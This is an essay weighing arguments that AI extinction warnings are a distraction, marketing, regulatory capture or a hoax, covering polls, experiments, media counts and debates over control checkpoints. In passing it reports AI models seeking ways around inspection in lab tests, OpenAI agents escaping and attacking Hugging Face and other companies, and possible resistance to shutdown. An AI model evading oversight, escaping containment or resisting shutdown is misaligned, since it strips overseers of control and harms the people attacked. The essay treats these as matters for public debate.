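The argument depends on attention being limited, and Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, are among the few critics who explain how the limit would work. People and institutions can attend to only so much, and they copy each other's choices about what to attend to, so one subject can take over. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which subject would lose attention. Time spent on extinction might come out of time for algorithmic bias, or out of time for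 something unrelated to AI. A frightening story about AI might also make people more curious about its other problems. Swoboda and colleagues do concede some real trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to stop a superintelligence.

The hardest premise for the critics to defend in the paper's reconstruction is that talk of extinction *causes* the four effects. It would be enough for Gebru's case if powerful people found the warnings useful, even if the warnings didn't make Sam Altman powerful. Most of the paper's objections wouldn't apply to this weaker premise, but it would also support a weaker conclusion, about how some companies behave rather than about the warnings themselves.

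The Distraction Argument also combines two claims that need different evidence. Talk of extinction might change what ordinary people worry about, or it might change what governments, funders and the press focus on while the public's worries stay the same.

### A test on ordinary people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about ordinary people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, and nobody could take part twice. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

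Researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, depending on the group. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways: how capable AI is of causing them, how likely they are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the Distraction Argument is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time.

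| Rating of present harms | Study | Change compared with reading nothing | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

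A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, enough for a few to fall below that threshold by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards. After the adjustment, the only clear result is that people who read about extinction in Study 1 thought AI *more* capable of causing present harm.

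The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is a fair-sized effect that only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi report it but give it little weight because it did not recur in the larger Study 3. That is probably right, but Study 3 differed from Study 2 in ways that could matter. It had no British participants, and everyone rated every kind of risk, whereas in Study 2 each person rated one statement of each kind. Another British study could help show whether the drop was due to chance.

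In every group of Study 3, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the two about equally for impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi took this to mean that people "are much more worried" about present risks. The ratings don't quite show that. People would naturally rate bias and misinformation as likely because both are already happening, but they can still worry about a harm they consider far less likely.

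The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract people from present harms. But participants answered soon after a single reading, so the experiments don't measure the effect of years of such headlines. The control group had also heard the warnings during 2023, so the experiments tested only the effect of hearing them again. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a voter who writes one letter to a senator has to choose a subject. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the first two studies to rank risks, and Study 1 offered them a petition to sign, but the published article concentrates on the ratings.

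Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether institutions' agendas are affected. But it also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the worry that influential plans for governing AI can leave well-documented harms in a "visibility gap".

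### What governments, funders and the press attend to

The earliest evidence on institutions comes from a blogger who works in AI governance and admits to leaning towards the side that worries about extinction. At the end of 2023, he collected data on what happened to present harms after that spring's warnings about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on his data.

Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics went up, and well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers faster. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and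 lost jobs.

Almost everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT, so present harms could have gained searches and grants and still ended up with less than they would have had if nobody had mentioned extinction. The blogger tried to correct for this with a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI. Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in extinction was associated with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly less in copyright, by 0.3 standard deviations in each case. He called the evidence weak because the estimates are valid only if nothing else drove both kinds of search.

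The critics' best example is Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally takes up global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than habitat loss. This is a fair explanation of the agenda, but it would be less reassuring to people whose concerns never get a summit.

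Later counts of news coverage suggest that extinction did not crowd out other concerns about AI, at least up to 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported a negative effect of AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of them, social harms such as job losses and political deception in 50.6%, and legal harms such as privacy violations and discrimination in 32.9%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise found that journalists stress tangible harms to society more than researchers do.

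Environmental damage appeared in only 1.86% of the articles, which supports Bender's claim that the press neglects it. But there is no evidence in these figures that attention to extinction reduced coverage of it. Outlets on the right mentioned extinction more often than those on the left (9.1% against 6.8%) and the environment less often (0.7% against 2.4%), though this probably reflects their politics more than a lack of space to cover both.

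These percentages are approximate because an OpenAI model sorted the articles, and it put about 15% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category. The study also gave every article equal weight, so an extinction warning on a front page counted the same as a paragraph about copyright on page 20. The count ends almost two years before Coxon's post.

American state governments have paid little attention to extinction risk from AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one, mostly between 2023 and 2025, with a collection of research documents that classify AI risks.

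| Risk | Share of state reports that mention it | Share of research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human values | 0% | 48% |

If anything distracted these committees from present harms, it was enthusiasm for AI's benefits, which they discussed in more depth than its risks in every sector. For farming, they mentioned no risks at all. Eleven of the 18 had economic growth among their aims. But state committees deal with schools, benefits offices and local employers, so they may be especially unlikely to debate superintelligence. Congress in late 2026 is a more natural setting for that debate, and nobody has yet done the same count there.

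Less is known about whether warnings of extinction divert money. Marcus thinks people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. That would support the Distraction Argument only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, but many of the donors became interested in AI because of the risk of extinction.

Distraction certainly happens on a small scale. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes a reporter named Reisner, who recalled that Yoshua Bengio warned that powerful AI might one day influence public opinion but didn't mention the fake videos that already do. A speaker with only an hour has to leave something out. But politicians can also discuss future dangers and present harms together. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* criticises Bernie Sanders for his dealings with Eliezer Yudkowsky, but acknowledges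 that Sanders sees his warnings about AI and jobs as part of his long support for workers, and that both men want a moratorium on building data centres.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, once accepted the Distraction Argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks the two groups of campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they generally refuse to work together. The evidence up to 2024 supports him better than it does the argument's proponents. But it does not cover the autumn of 2026, when extinction led the news for weeks and chief executives met with presidents and ambassadors, as those proponents had warned would happen.

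### Whether it is enough to fix human failings

In September 2026 Gebru asked a WIRED interviewer whether a bridge can decide to collapse. When one does, she said, people ask who built it to be so flimsy, and nobody analyses the bridge's ethics (passage shared on Mastodon by Moskovitz, 2026). After the 2023 extinction statement, the roboticist Noel Sharkey blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". For example, according to the photo caption in Jacobin's article, exaggerating what AI can do encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready.

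Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailty here covers ignorance, bias, carelessness, greed and malice, in organisations as well as individuals. In slightly shortened form, it goes:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people fail in one of these ways.
2. So people can reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
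4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

The opening premise about human frailty is either doubtful or empty. Many researchers could each publish a harmless result, and someone's combination of those results could turn out to be deadly, perhaps without anyone having been careless. A defender can answer that it is careless to combine results without checking them, and to hand research over to AI agents. But if every such case counts as frailty, the premise applies to any accident with any technology, and "reduce human failings" is no longer useful advice.

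The bigger problem with the last step is that somebody has to study how the disaster would happen to know which failings matter. Gebru's bridge example shows this. Builders need permits and inspections because engineers spent a long time working out why bridges fall down, often by studying the wreckage. After an extinction, there would be no wreckage to learn from. AI also differs from bridges in that some models have looked for ways around inspection in laboratory tests.

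Swoboda and colleagues add that human weaknesses may prevent people from correcting those same weaknesses in time. Leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so much about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong, and nobody can say for certain which.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. Permits, liability and decent security would reduce the danger from AI whether or not superintelligence is coming, and a government could start on them immediately. Swoboda and colleagues accept this more modest version. In the attack on Hugging Face, better containment by people might have prevented the harm, and it also helped to know that an AI agent might try to escape.

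### Whether people would stop in time

The psychologist Steven Pinker has the shortest version of the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. One can always imagine an all-powerful, malevolent computer, he wrote, and the way to deal with it is "don't build one". The argument grants that superintelligence may be possible and hostile, then lists the points at which people could still prevent the worst:

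- They can decide not to build it.
- They can keep control of the electricity, chips and data centres it needs.
- They can refuse to automate the whole economy.
- They can keep it away from weapons of mass destruction.
- They can switch it off.

At each checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene, the argument goes, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

Richards and colleagues make the fullest public case that extinction is the wrong thing to worry about. They think a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for power and hardware, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. In their view, only a fully automated economy would end this dependence, and that is a long way off. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice the problem and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was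 calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop the system at any checkpoint after it exists. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down.

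A defender can fairly object that the argument rules out every barrier by definition, because it assumes a system better than people at everything that matters. Real systems arrive in stages. A model good enough to try something dangerous would probably come before one good enough to succeed, and its failure would be a warning. Intelligence alone also wouldn't build a chip factory overnight. However, people may not notice the economy becoming automated, since companies could hand over one task after another for sensible reasons without ever facing a single decision about all of them.

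Swoboda and colleagues think that choosing not to build is more promising, but they see two obstacles. Models often develop new abilities that nobody predicted, so developers might not know what they are about to build. And no frontier developer joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for, although much less money was at stake then.

Both sides could cite the events of summer 2026, when AI agents attacked real companies. Nobody died, and people learned what such systems could do while they could still do something about it, which is how the checkpoints are supposed to work. But OpenAI went on to train a stronger model. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, takes the Hugging Face attack as typical of the damage to expect, more "cyber mayhem" than catastrophe, and calls such harm "entirely avoidable". It may well be, but people often fail to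 prevent avoidable harm.

The argument gives no reason to expect that anyone will use the opportunity to stop, and people are more likely to use it if they are worried. Campaigners for a pause agree with Pinker that the way to deal with a dangerous superintelligence is not to build one, but they think someone is about to build it.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough to ignore

All three arguments rest on a disagreement about how big the risk is. If the chance of extinction from AI were one in a trillion, even a little attention to it would be wasted, and critics could rightly complain without showing that it drew attention from other problems. If the chance is anywhere near Hubinger's 10%, calling it a distraction seems odd.

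The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, thinks critics get the burden of proof wrong. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies to the Nature editorial with a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. For a danger to eight billion people, Price suggests borrowing a standard from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. A critic would need to be about that sure before setting the warnings aside.

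One worry is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price answers that we should listen to people with relevant expertise, and that the probabilities leading AI scientists give are far from tiny. His answer justifies looking into the danger, but it is a weaker guide to how much to spend on it, because nobody can check whether those probabilities are any good and because slowing AI down has drawbacks of its own. Price wants the same institutions to deal with both this danger and present harms, without making the present harms wait.

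*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) defends the low estimate. It argues that in 60 years of talk about an intelligence explosion, nobody has seen an AI system improve itself in a runaway loop or scheme against its makers, so people should lower their estimate of the risk and govern the harms they can observe. But the absence of such behavior is evidence against the risk only if we would have expected to see it by now. No computer in 1985 could have redesigned itself, even if superintelligence is a real danger, so most of those 60 years provide very little evidence. The last year provides more, and the summer's attacks and Amodei's report that AI now speeds up its own development point the other way. Neither amounts to superintelligence, but one can no longer argue that nothing like this has ever happened.

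Marcus raises a different doubt, which is harder to answer with the summer's events. He expects superintelligence eventually, but he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a machine with the motive and the intelligence to kill everyone would manage it. Winning a war is much easier than leaving no survivors, and he thinks the people who warn of extinction know very little about wars. His objection is strong against the claim that "AI could kill us all", but weaker against Bostrom's wider idea of existential risk, which includes catastrophes that people survive.

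## Dismissals aimed at the speakers and their motives

Marcus and Price disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone, but many of the people who replied to Coxon in September 2026 argued about Coxon, his colleagues or their employers instead. They called the warning an advertisement, a power grab, an organised campaign, a fantasy or a hoax. Some of these charges conflict, because some critics think the speakers don't believe what they are saying, while others think they are zealots.

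### When a motive matters

Rejecting a claim because of who makes it is a fallacy called *ad hominem* ("against the person"). But people who can't check a claim themselves have to rely on the speaker, so they can reasonably ask whether the speaker would say the same thing if it were false.

If AI companies would warn of existential risk whether or not it was real, their warnings aren't evidence for the risk, but they aren't evidence against it either. Critics of the companies often miss this and go from "they would say that anyway" to "so it isn't true". Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1% chance that the wiring is dangerous, and an electrician says it is. If electricians say so 90% of the time when wiring is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe, the homeowner should raise the estimate to about 8%. If the homeowner then learns that this electrician tells everybody the same thing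 because rewiring pays well, the estimate should go back to 1%. It shouldn't go to zero, because the electrician's greed doesn't make the wiring safe.

The discount also applies only to claims that people have to take on trust. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is almost entirely a matter of trust, but anyone can examine the steps of the argument that an AI system would resist a shutdown, whoever makes it. The attack on Hugging Face isn't just a matter of trust either, since the victim and outside investigators also know about it.

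Speakers can also have a motive to keep quiet. American courts generally bar second-hand testimony but allow some statements that harm the person who made them, on the theory that people seldom say such things unless they believe them. By that reasoning, an AI company's talk of extinction is more likely to be sincere if it hurts the company.

### Whether the warning is marketing

Bode thinks doomsday talk helps technology companies "overstate the capabilities of their software" and distances executives from their own bad choices. He also makes a version of the Distraction Argument. In his October essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can comprehend. He thinks calling the inventions dangerous flatters these men further, because it implies that only a special genius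 could have made something so dangerous.

AI companies do gain from making their systems seem powerful, especially with investors who are paying for superintelligence and want to hear that it is close. But making the systems seem uncontrollable doesn't help sell them in the same way. A business considering letting an AI agent handle its accounts won't be reassured to hear that such agents have attacked strangers.

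According to Coxon, AI executives admit to more fear in private than in public, whereas advertisers exaggerate in public. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cite a colleague's report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models have become too dangerous to release, and that some want their employers to stop training new ones. A rumour about a secret model can excite investors, but it makes little sense as advertising because nobody can buy the model.

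The timing doesn't fit the marketing theory well either. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That was ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, and nearly eight years before it released ChatGPT. The fear probably did help OpenAI attract staff and donors later, but that doesn't show it was insincere.

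Some people who warn about AI have taken risks to do so. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later backed down and let him keep them. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and Bengio is an academic who doesn't work for a frontier developer. Bode objects that Coxon spoke up only after making "a small fortune". That may be a reason to admire Coxon less, but it doesn't explain why he would want to advertise two companies he had left.

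If the warnings are an advertising campaign, they have also had harmful side effects. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability". Nobody has measured whether talk of extinction brings in more money than it costs.

Ball himself weakens the charge when he writes that the companies have promoted their myth so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". If they do, they aren't lying, and the complaint is that they have fooled themselves. That may be true, but a critic would need to show where their reasoning goes wrong, which means arguing about the danger itself.

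### Whether the companies want rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it, often to keep competitors out. In his Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

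The best-known person to make this charge about AI is David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. He first replied to Amodei within a day of the September essay, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, since the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. But he objected to what they wanted in return, writing that they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic".

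After Amodei's second essay on 30 November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that they don't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. The economics are sound, since a $5 million audit is trivial for a company with sales of $10 billion and ruinous for one with sales of $5 million.

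The suspicion extends beyond the right. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. VandeHei and Allen pointed out that most businesses have always fought limits on competition, and concluded that when AI companies beg for limits, "maybe we should believe them". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted their article and added that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors.

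An AI executive can sincerely believe the technology is dangerous and also stand to gain from regulating it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers had supported the same laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Evidence that a rule would benefit Anthropic therefore doesn't show that the company made up the danger, though its preferred rule could still be a bad one even if the danger is real.

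The companies' specific proposals are better evidence of their motives than their tone. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Such limits would stop the leading companies first, since a start-up far behind them could carry on for years, but they might also stop anyone from overtaking the leaders.

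Erickson's column suggests a useful test of whether a company wants regulation only as a barrier against competitors. Such a company would ask for audits and avoid the subject of liability, because audits cost a large company roughly the same whether or not its product hurts anybody, whereas liability costs more as the harm grows. Erickson notes that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. Anthropic could make its position clear by supporting or opposing the liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act.

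Other evidence fits the capture theory less well. By Hashim's account, the bill Anthropic circulated in October was weak, which looks more like ordinary lobbying for light rules than an attempt to impose costs on competitors. Anthropic has also done some of what Sacks told it to do. Amodei wrote that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to require before a new model helps build its successor. These sacrifices are small and reported by the company itself, but a company that only wanted to burden others would not need to make them.

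Sacks has a more specific complaint, that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Amodei named it as the kind of group that should get access. If Sacks is right, that is a reason to choose a different inspector, perhaps one from the government, but not to leave the models uninspected.

### Whether it was a coordinated campaign

Three days after Coxon resigned, the conservative site PJ Media published *The Birth of a Panic* (Thorne, 2026), which asked whether somebody had orchestrated the launch of a "new narrative". Thorne compared the reaction to earlier waves of "hysteria" over subjects including climate change, George Floyd, COVID and data centres, and wrote that none of it was an accident.

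Erickson's column has more evidence. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted. The first three accounts to amplify him belong to people who run groups that have received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the donations of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. In 2022 Coxon took a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor. In Parker Thayer's sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted the thread, 76% were foreign.

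The newspaper's timing shows planning, but people who publicly accuse their employers often speak to a reporter first. The funding shows that the people who work on AI safety know each other and depend on a few donors, so it is fair not to count their groups as independent voices. But those people would have shared the post without instructions, because it said what they already believed. The foreign accounts prove very little, because most users of X live outside the United States and Coxon is British.

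Showing that the campaign was dishonest would require evidence that Coxon didn't believe what he wrote, or that someone paid him or told him what to say. Neither Thorne nor Erickson offers any. They also have to explain why people with money in Anthropic would arrange, shortly before it sold shares to the public, for the world to hear that the company was gambling with everyone's lives. According to the column, regulation would give a loss-making company a cheap advantage over Meta, which makes large profits and releases open models. That plan would be risky, because nobody could predict how Congress would respond to the outrage.

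Thorne's broader theory is even weaker. If every wave of public alarm is a funded operation, then finding that another one was funded doesn't help anyone tell a false alarm from a real danger.

At the end of the column, Erickson discloses that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of it after he asked it to "pull the threads together". Claude concluded that there was a well-orchestrated campaign. But a chatbot has no access to its maker's secret plans, and Claude was working with the threads Erickson asked about, so its conclusion is not inside evidence. The column also wrongly dates Sacks's reply to a Friday, although news outlets had already reported it on Sunday 13 September, the day after the essay, and credits Moskovitz with leading Anthropic's first big funding round, which Tallinn led.

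### Trump's "hoax"

Trump spent much of Monday 14 September posting about AI on Truth Social. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for* (Shalev, 2026) quotes both remarks and his jibe that Amodei was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel.'"

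In other posts that day, Trump said that the people who warn about AI and complain about data centres had recently said the same about climate change. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities, and getting rid of us all" (Eastman, *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax*, 2026). He also described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him. A week later, on 21 September, Trump was still blaming "the same people" and insisting that robots would not be attacking anyone soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026).

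A hoax is a deliberate deception, so the charge needs evidence that the people giving the warning know it to be false. Trump instead asked when anyone had ever seen the leaders of an industry call for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). If he is right about the consequences, the leaders probably didn't invent the danger, because people rarely try to ruin themselves. That would weaken both his charge and Sacks's view that the leaders expect to profit.

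Trump's claim about "the same people" is partly an argument from track record. Such an argument can be legitimate, since someone whose past alarms were all false deserves less attention the next time, but Trump's claim isn't accurate. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, shared a stage with Bernie Sanders that week to call for curbs on AI. Coxon said on Fox News that he agreed with Trump that global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed, a remark Bode holds against him. Mainstream climate scientists never predicted that the world would soon be "extinguished".

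Even people who find the alarm ridiculous accept that some of the events behind it happened. Sharp thinks the reporting on the Hugging Face attack was too dramatic and the damage very limited, but he doesn't doubt that OpenAI's agents escaped. Trump himself hosted the AI companies at the White House on 29 September to sign voluntary safety standards, which suggests he thinks there is some danger.

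### Fiction and faith

Bode calls the warnings "conspiracy theories that broadly anthropomorphize software" and says there is no evidence that software is about to gain "full human awareness". He is right about the evidence, but Coxon predicted self-improving superintelligence, which would not have to be conscious.

Ball argues more carefully that people find the story believable because they have heard so many others about intelligent machines. This is a good reason for suspicion, since familiar ideas seem more plausible than they are, but it isn't evidence that the story is false. Novelists also wrote about submarines and trips to the Moon before engineers made them possible. And films can make a danger easier to laugh off, as Trump did with his marching robots.

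The investor Marc Andreessen called the AI risk movement a cult in 2023 and compared it to older groups that expected the end of the world. In September 2026, Sharp described AI leaders as "zealous ideologues with high IQs" who have little experience of life outside San Francisco's technology industry. He grants that they may be sincere but thinks "some people are just crazy".

Sharp calls the fears "vague and unfalsifiable", and being unfalsifiable is one sign of a faith. The criticism is fair for extinction itself, which nobody could confirm afterwards. It is less fair to Amodei's prediction that agents may be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, because people will have a good idea whether he was right by September 2027. Hubinger's estimate doesn't sound like prophecy either, since it gives humanity a nearly 90% chance of surviving the decade. Yudkowsky and Soares, who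 declare in their book's title that everyone dies, fit the description better.

Sharp also points to Amodei's record, which is a much better argument than calling people crazy. In 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought their language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and it turned out to be fairly harmless. This suggests they were too quick to see danger, but it is poor evidence about how well Amodei can judge the risk of losing control of AI, because OpenAI was worried about people using GPT-2 to produce spam and fake news. Sharp's other example is Amodei's 2025 warning that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment as high as 20%. It's too early to count that warning as a failure.

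### Who counts as an expert

Bode calls Coxon a 27-year-old who was at Anthropic "barely long enough to get a meaningful bead on the lunch menu". This leaves out that Coxon spent most of his three years in the field at OpenAI. His youth also has little bearing on his main claim, because it was about what his colleagues believe, and a few months are enough to learn that.

Ball finds it odd that a "junior researcher" started such a panic, but he admits that the objection doesn't work against Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Critics who hold Coxon's lack of seniority against him should give Hinton's view some weight. Seniority doesn't settle the matter, though, because LeCun is as distinguished as Hinton and disagrees with him.

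Ball mainly criticises journalists, who in his view hardly asked where the claims came from and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He quotes Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Reporters construct expertise when they choose whom to present as an expert. If they get both the frightening view and the reassuring one from AI engineers, they have already treated the future of humanity as an engineering question by their choice of sources. Bode similarly writes that AI researchers are not sociologists, anthropologists or historians. Ball adds that politics and culture have few resources for criticising what technologists claim, so the industry sets the terms of the debate.

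These critics are right that building a system is different from predicting what it will do to the world. Any story that ends in extinction includes claims about weapons, governments and how people behave in a crisis, and a researcher who trains language models has no special knowledge of these. Sharp, for example, doubts that a rogue AI could start a nuclear war, because launch procedures require several people to act. A specialist in nuclear command could judge that much better than anyone at Anthropic.

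The usual reply is that developers know things outsiders do not. Sharp mentions one host of the podcast *Pod Save America* who takes the warnings seriously because they come from the people building the technology. Sharp thinks this is exactly backwards but gives no reason to ignore what developers have seen for themselves.

An announcement by Anthropic on 30 November shows how the two kinds of knowledge can work together. The company said that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. No outsider could have broken that news, but it took cryptographers to judge how bad it was. VandeHei and Allen report that the cryptographers noted the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but were still alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Reporters could cover extinction risk in the same way, by asking developers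 what their models can do and then asking specialists in biology, war or government what would follow.

### Motives on the other side

People who warn about AI also attack their opponents' motives. Campaigners for safety laws often bring up Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules and launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Critics also target Sacks. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept investments in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while shaping the government's AI policy. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. Jensen Huang, who has opposed Amodei all year over China and open-source AI, has a financial interest in the industry because he runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

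These facts should be treated the same way as Anthropic's share sale. They are a reason to check what Sacks and Huang say about the danger, but they don't show that audits are good for start-ups or that AI is likely to kill anyone. Money also doesn't reliably predict what people will say. Brockman helped pay for a campaign against strict rules, and a year later he asked for limits on superintelligence in the OpenAI memo he co-wrote.

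Attacks on motives work best against people at AI companies, who are on both sides of the debate. They work less well against Bengio, who warns of the risk, and against sceptics with no stake in the industry, such as Bender.

### What the public thinks of the speakers

In a September 2026 Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders were sincere in their warnings about existential risks, while only 26% thought the warnings were a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

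Yet 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

The two results are compatible because sincerity is only one part of trust. In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Someone who means what they say may still be incompetent or indifferent to other people's interests. In this case, believing the speaker is a reason for distrust, as it would be for passengers whose driver says the brakes may fail and keeps accelerating.

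Another difference is that Politico asked about a particular warning, while Quinnipiac asked about the leaders in general, so the answers to Quinnipiac could also reflect people's feelings about job losses, electricity bills or billionaires.

Many people must believe the warnings without trusting the people who give them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 24% trusted AI leaders. If about half the public thinks those leaders are sincere, and that half includes everyone who trusts them, then roughly a quarter of the public thinks they are sincere but doesn't trust them. This is only an estimate, because it combines two polls with different samples. The Quinnipiac poll alone gives a firmer figure. In it, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 74% distrusted the companies' leaders. Since these add up to 147%, at least 47% of respondents must have been both worried and distrustful.

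People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily side with the politicians who dismiss the danger. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported on 7 October that most American voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Trump had called those risks a hoax three weeks earlier.

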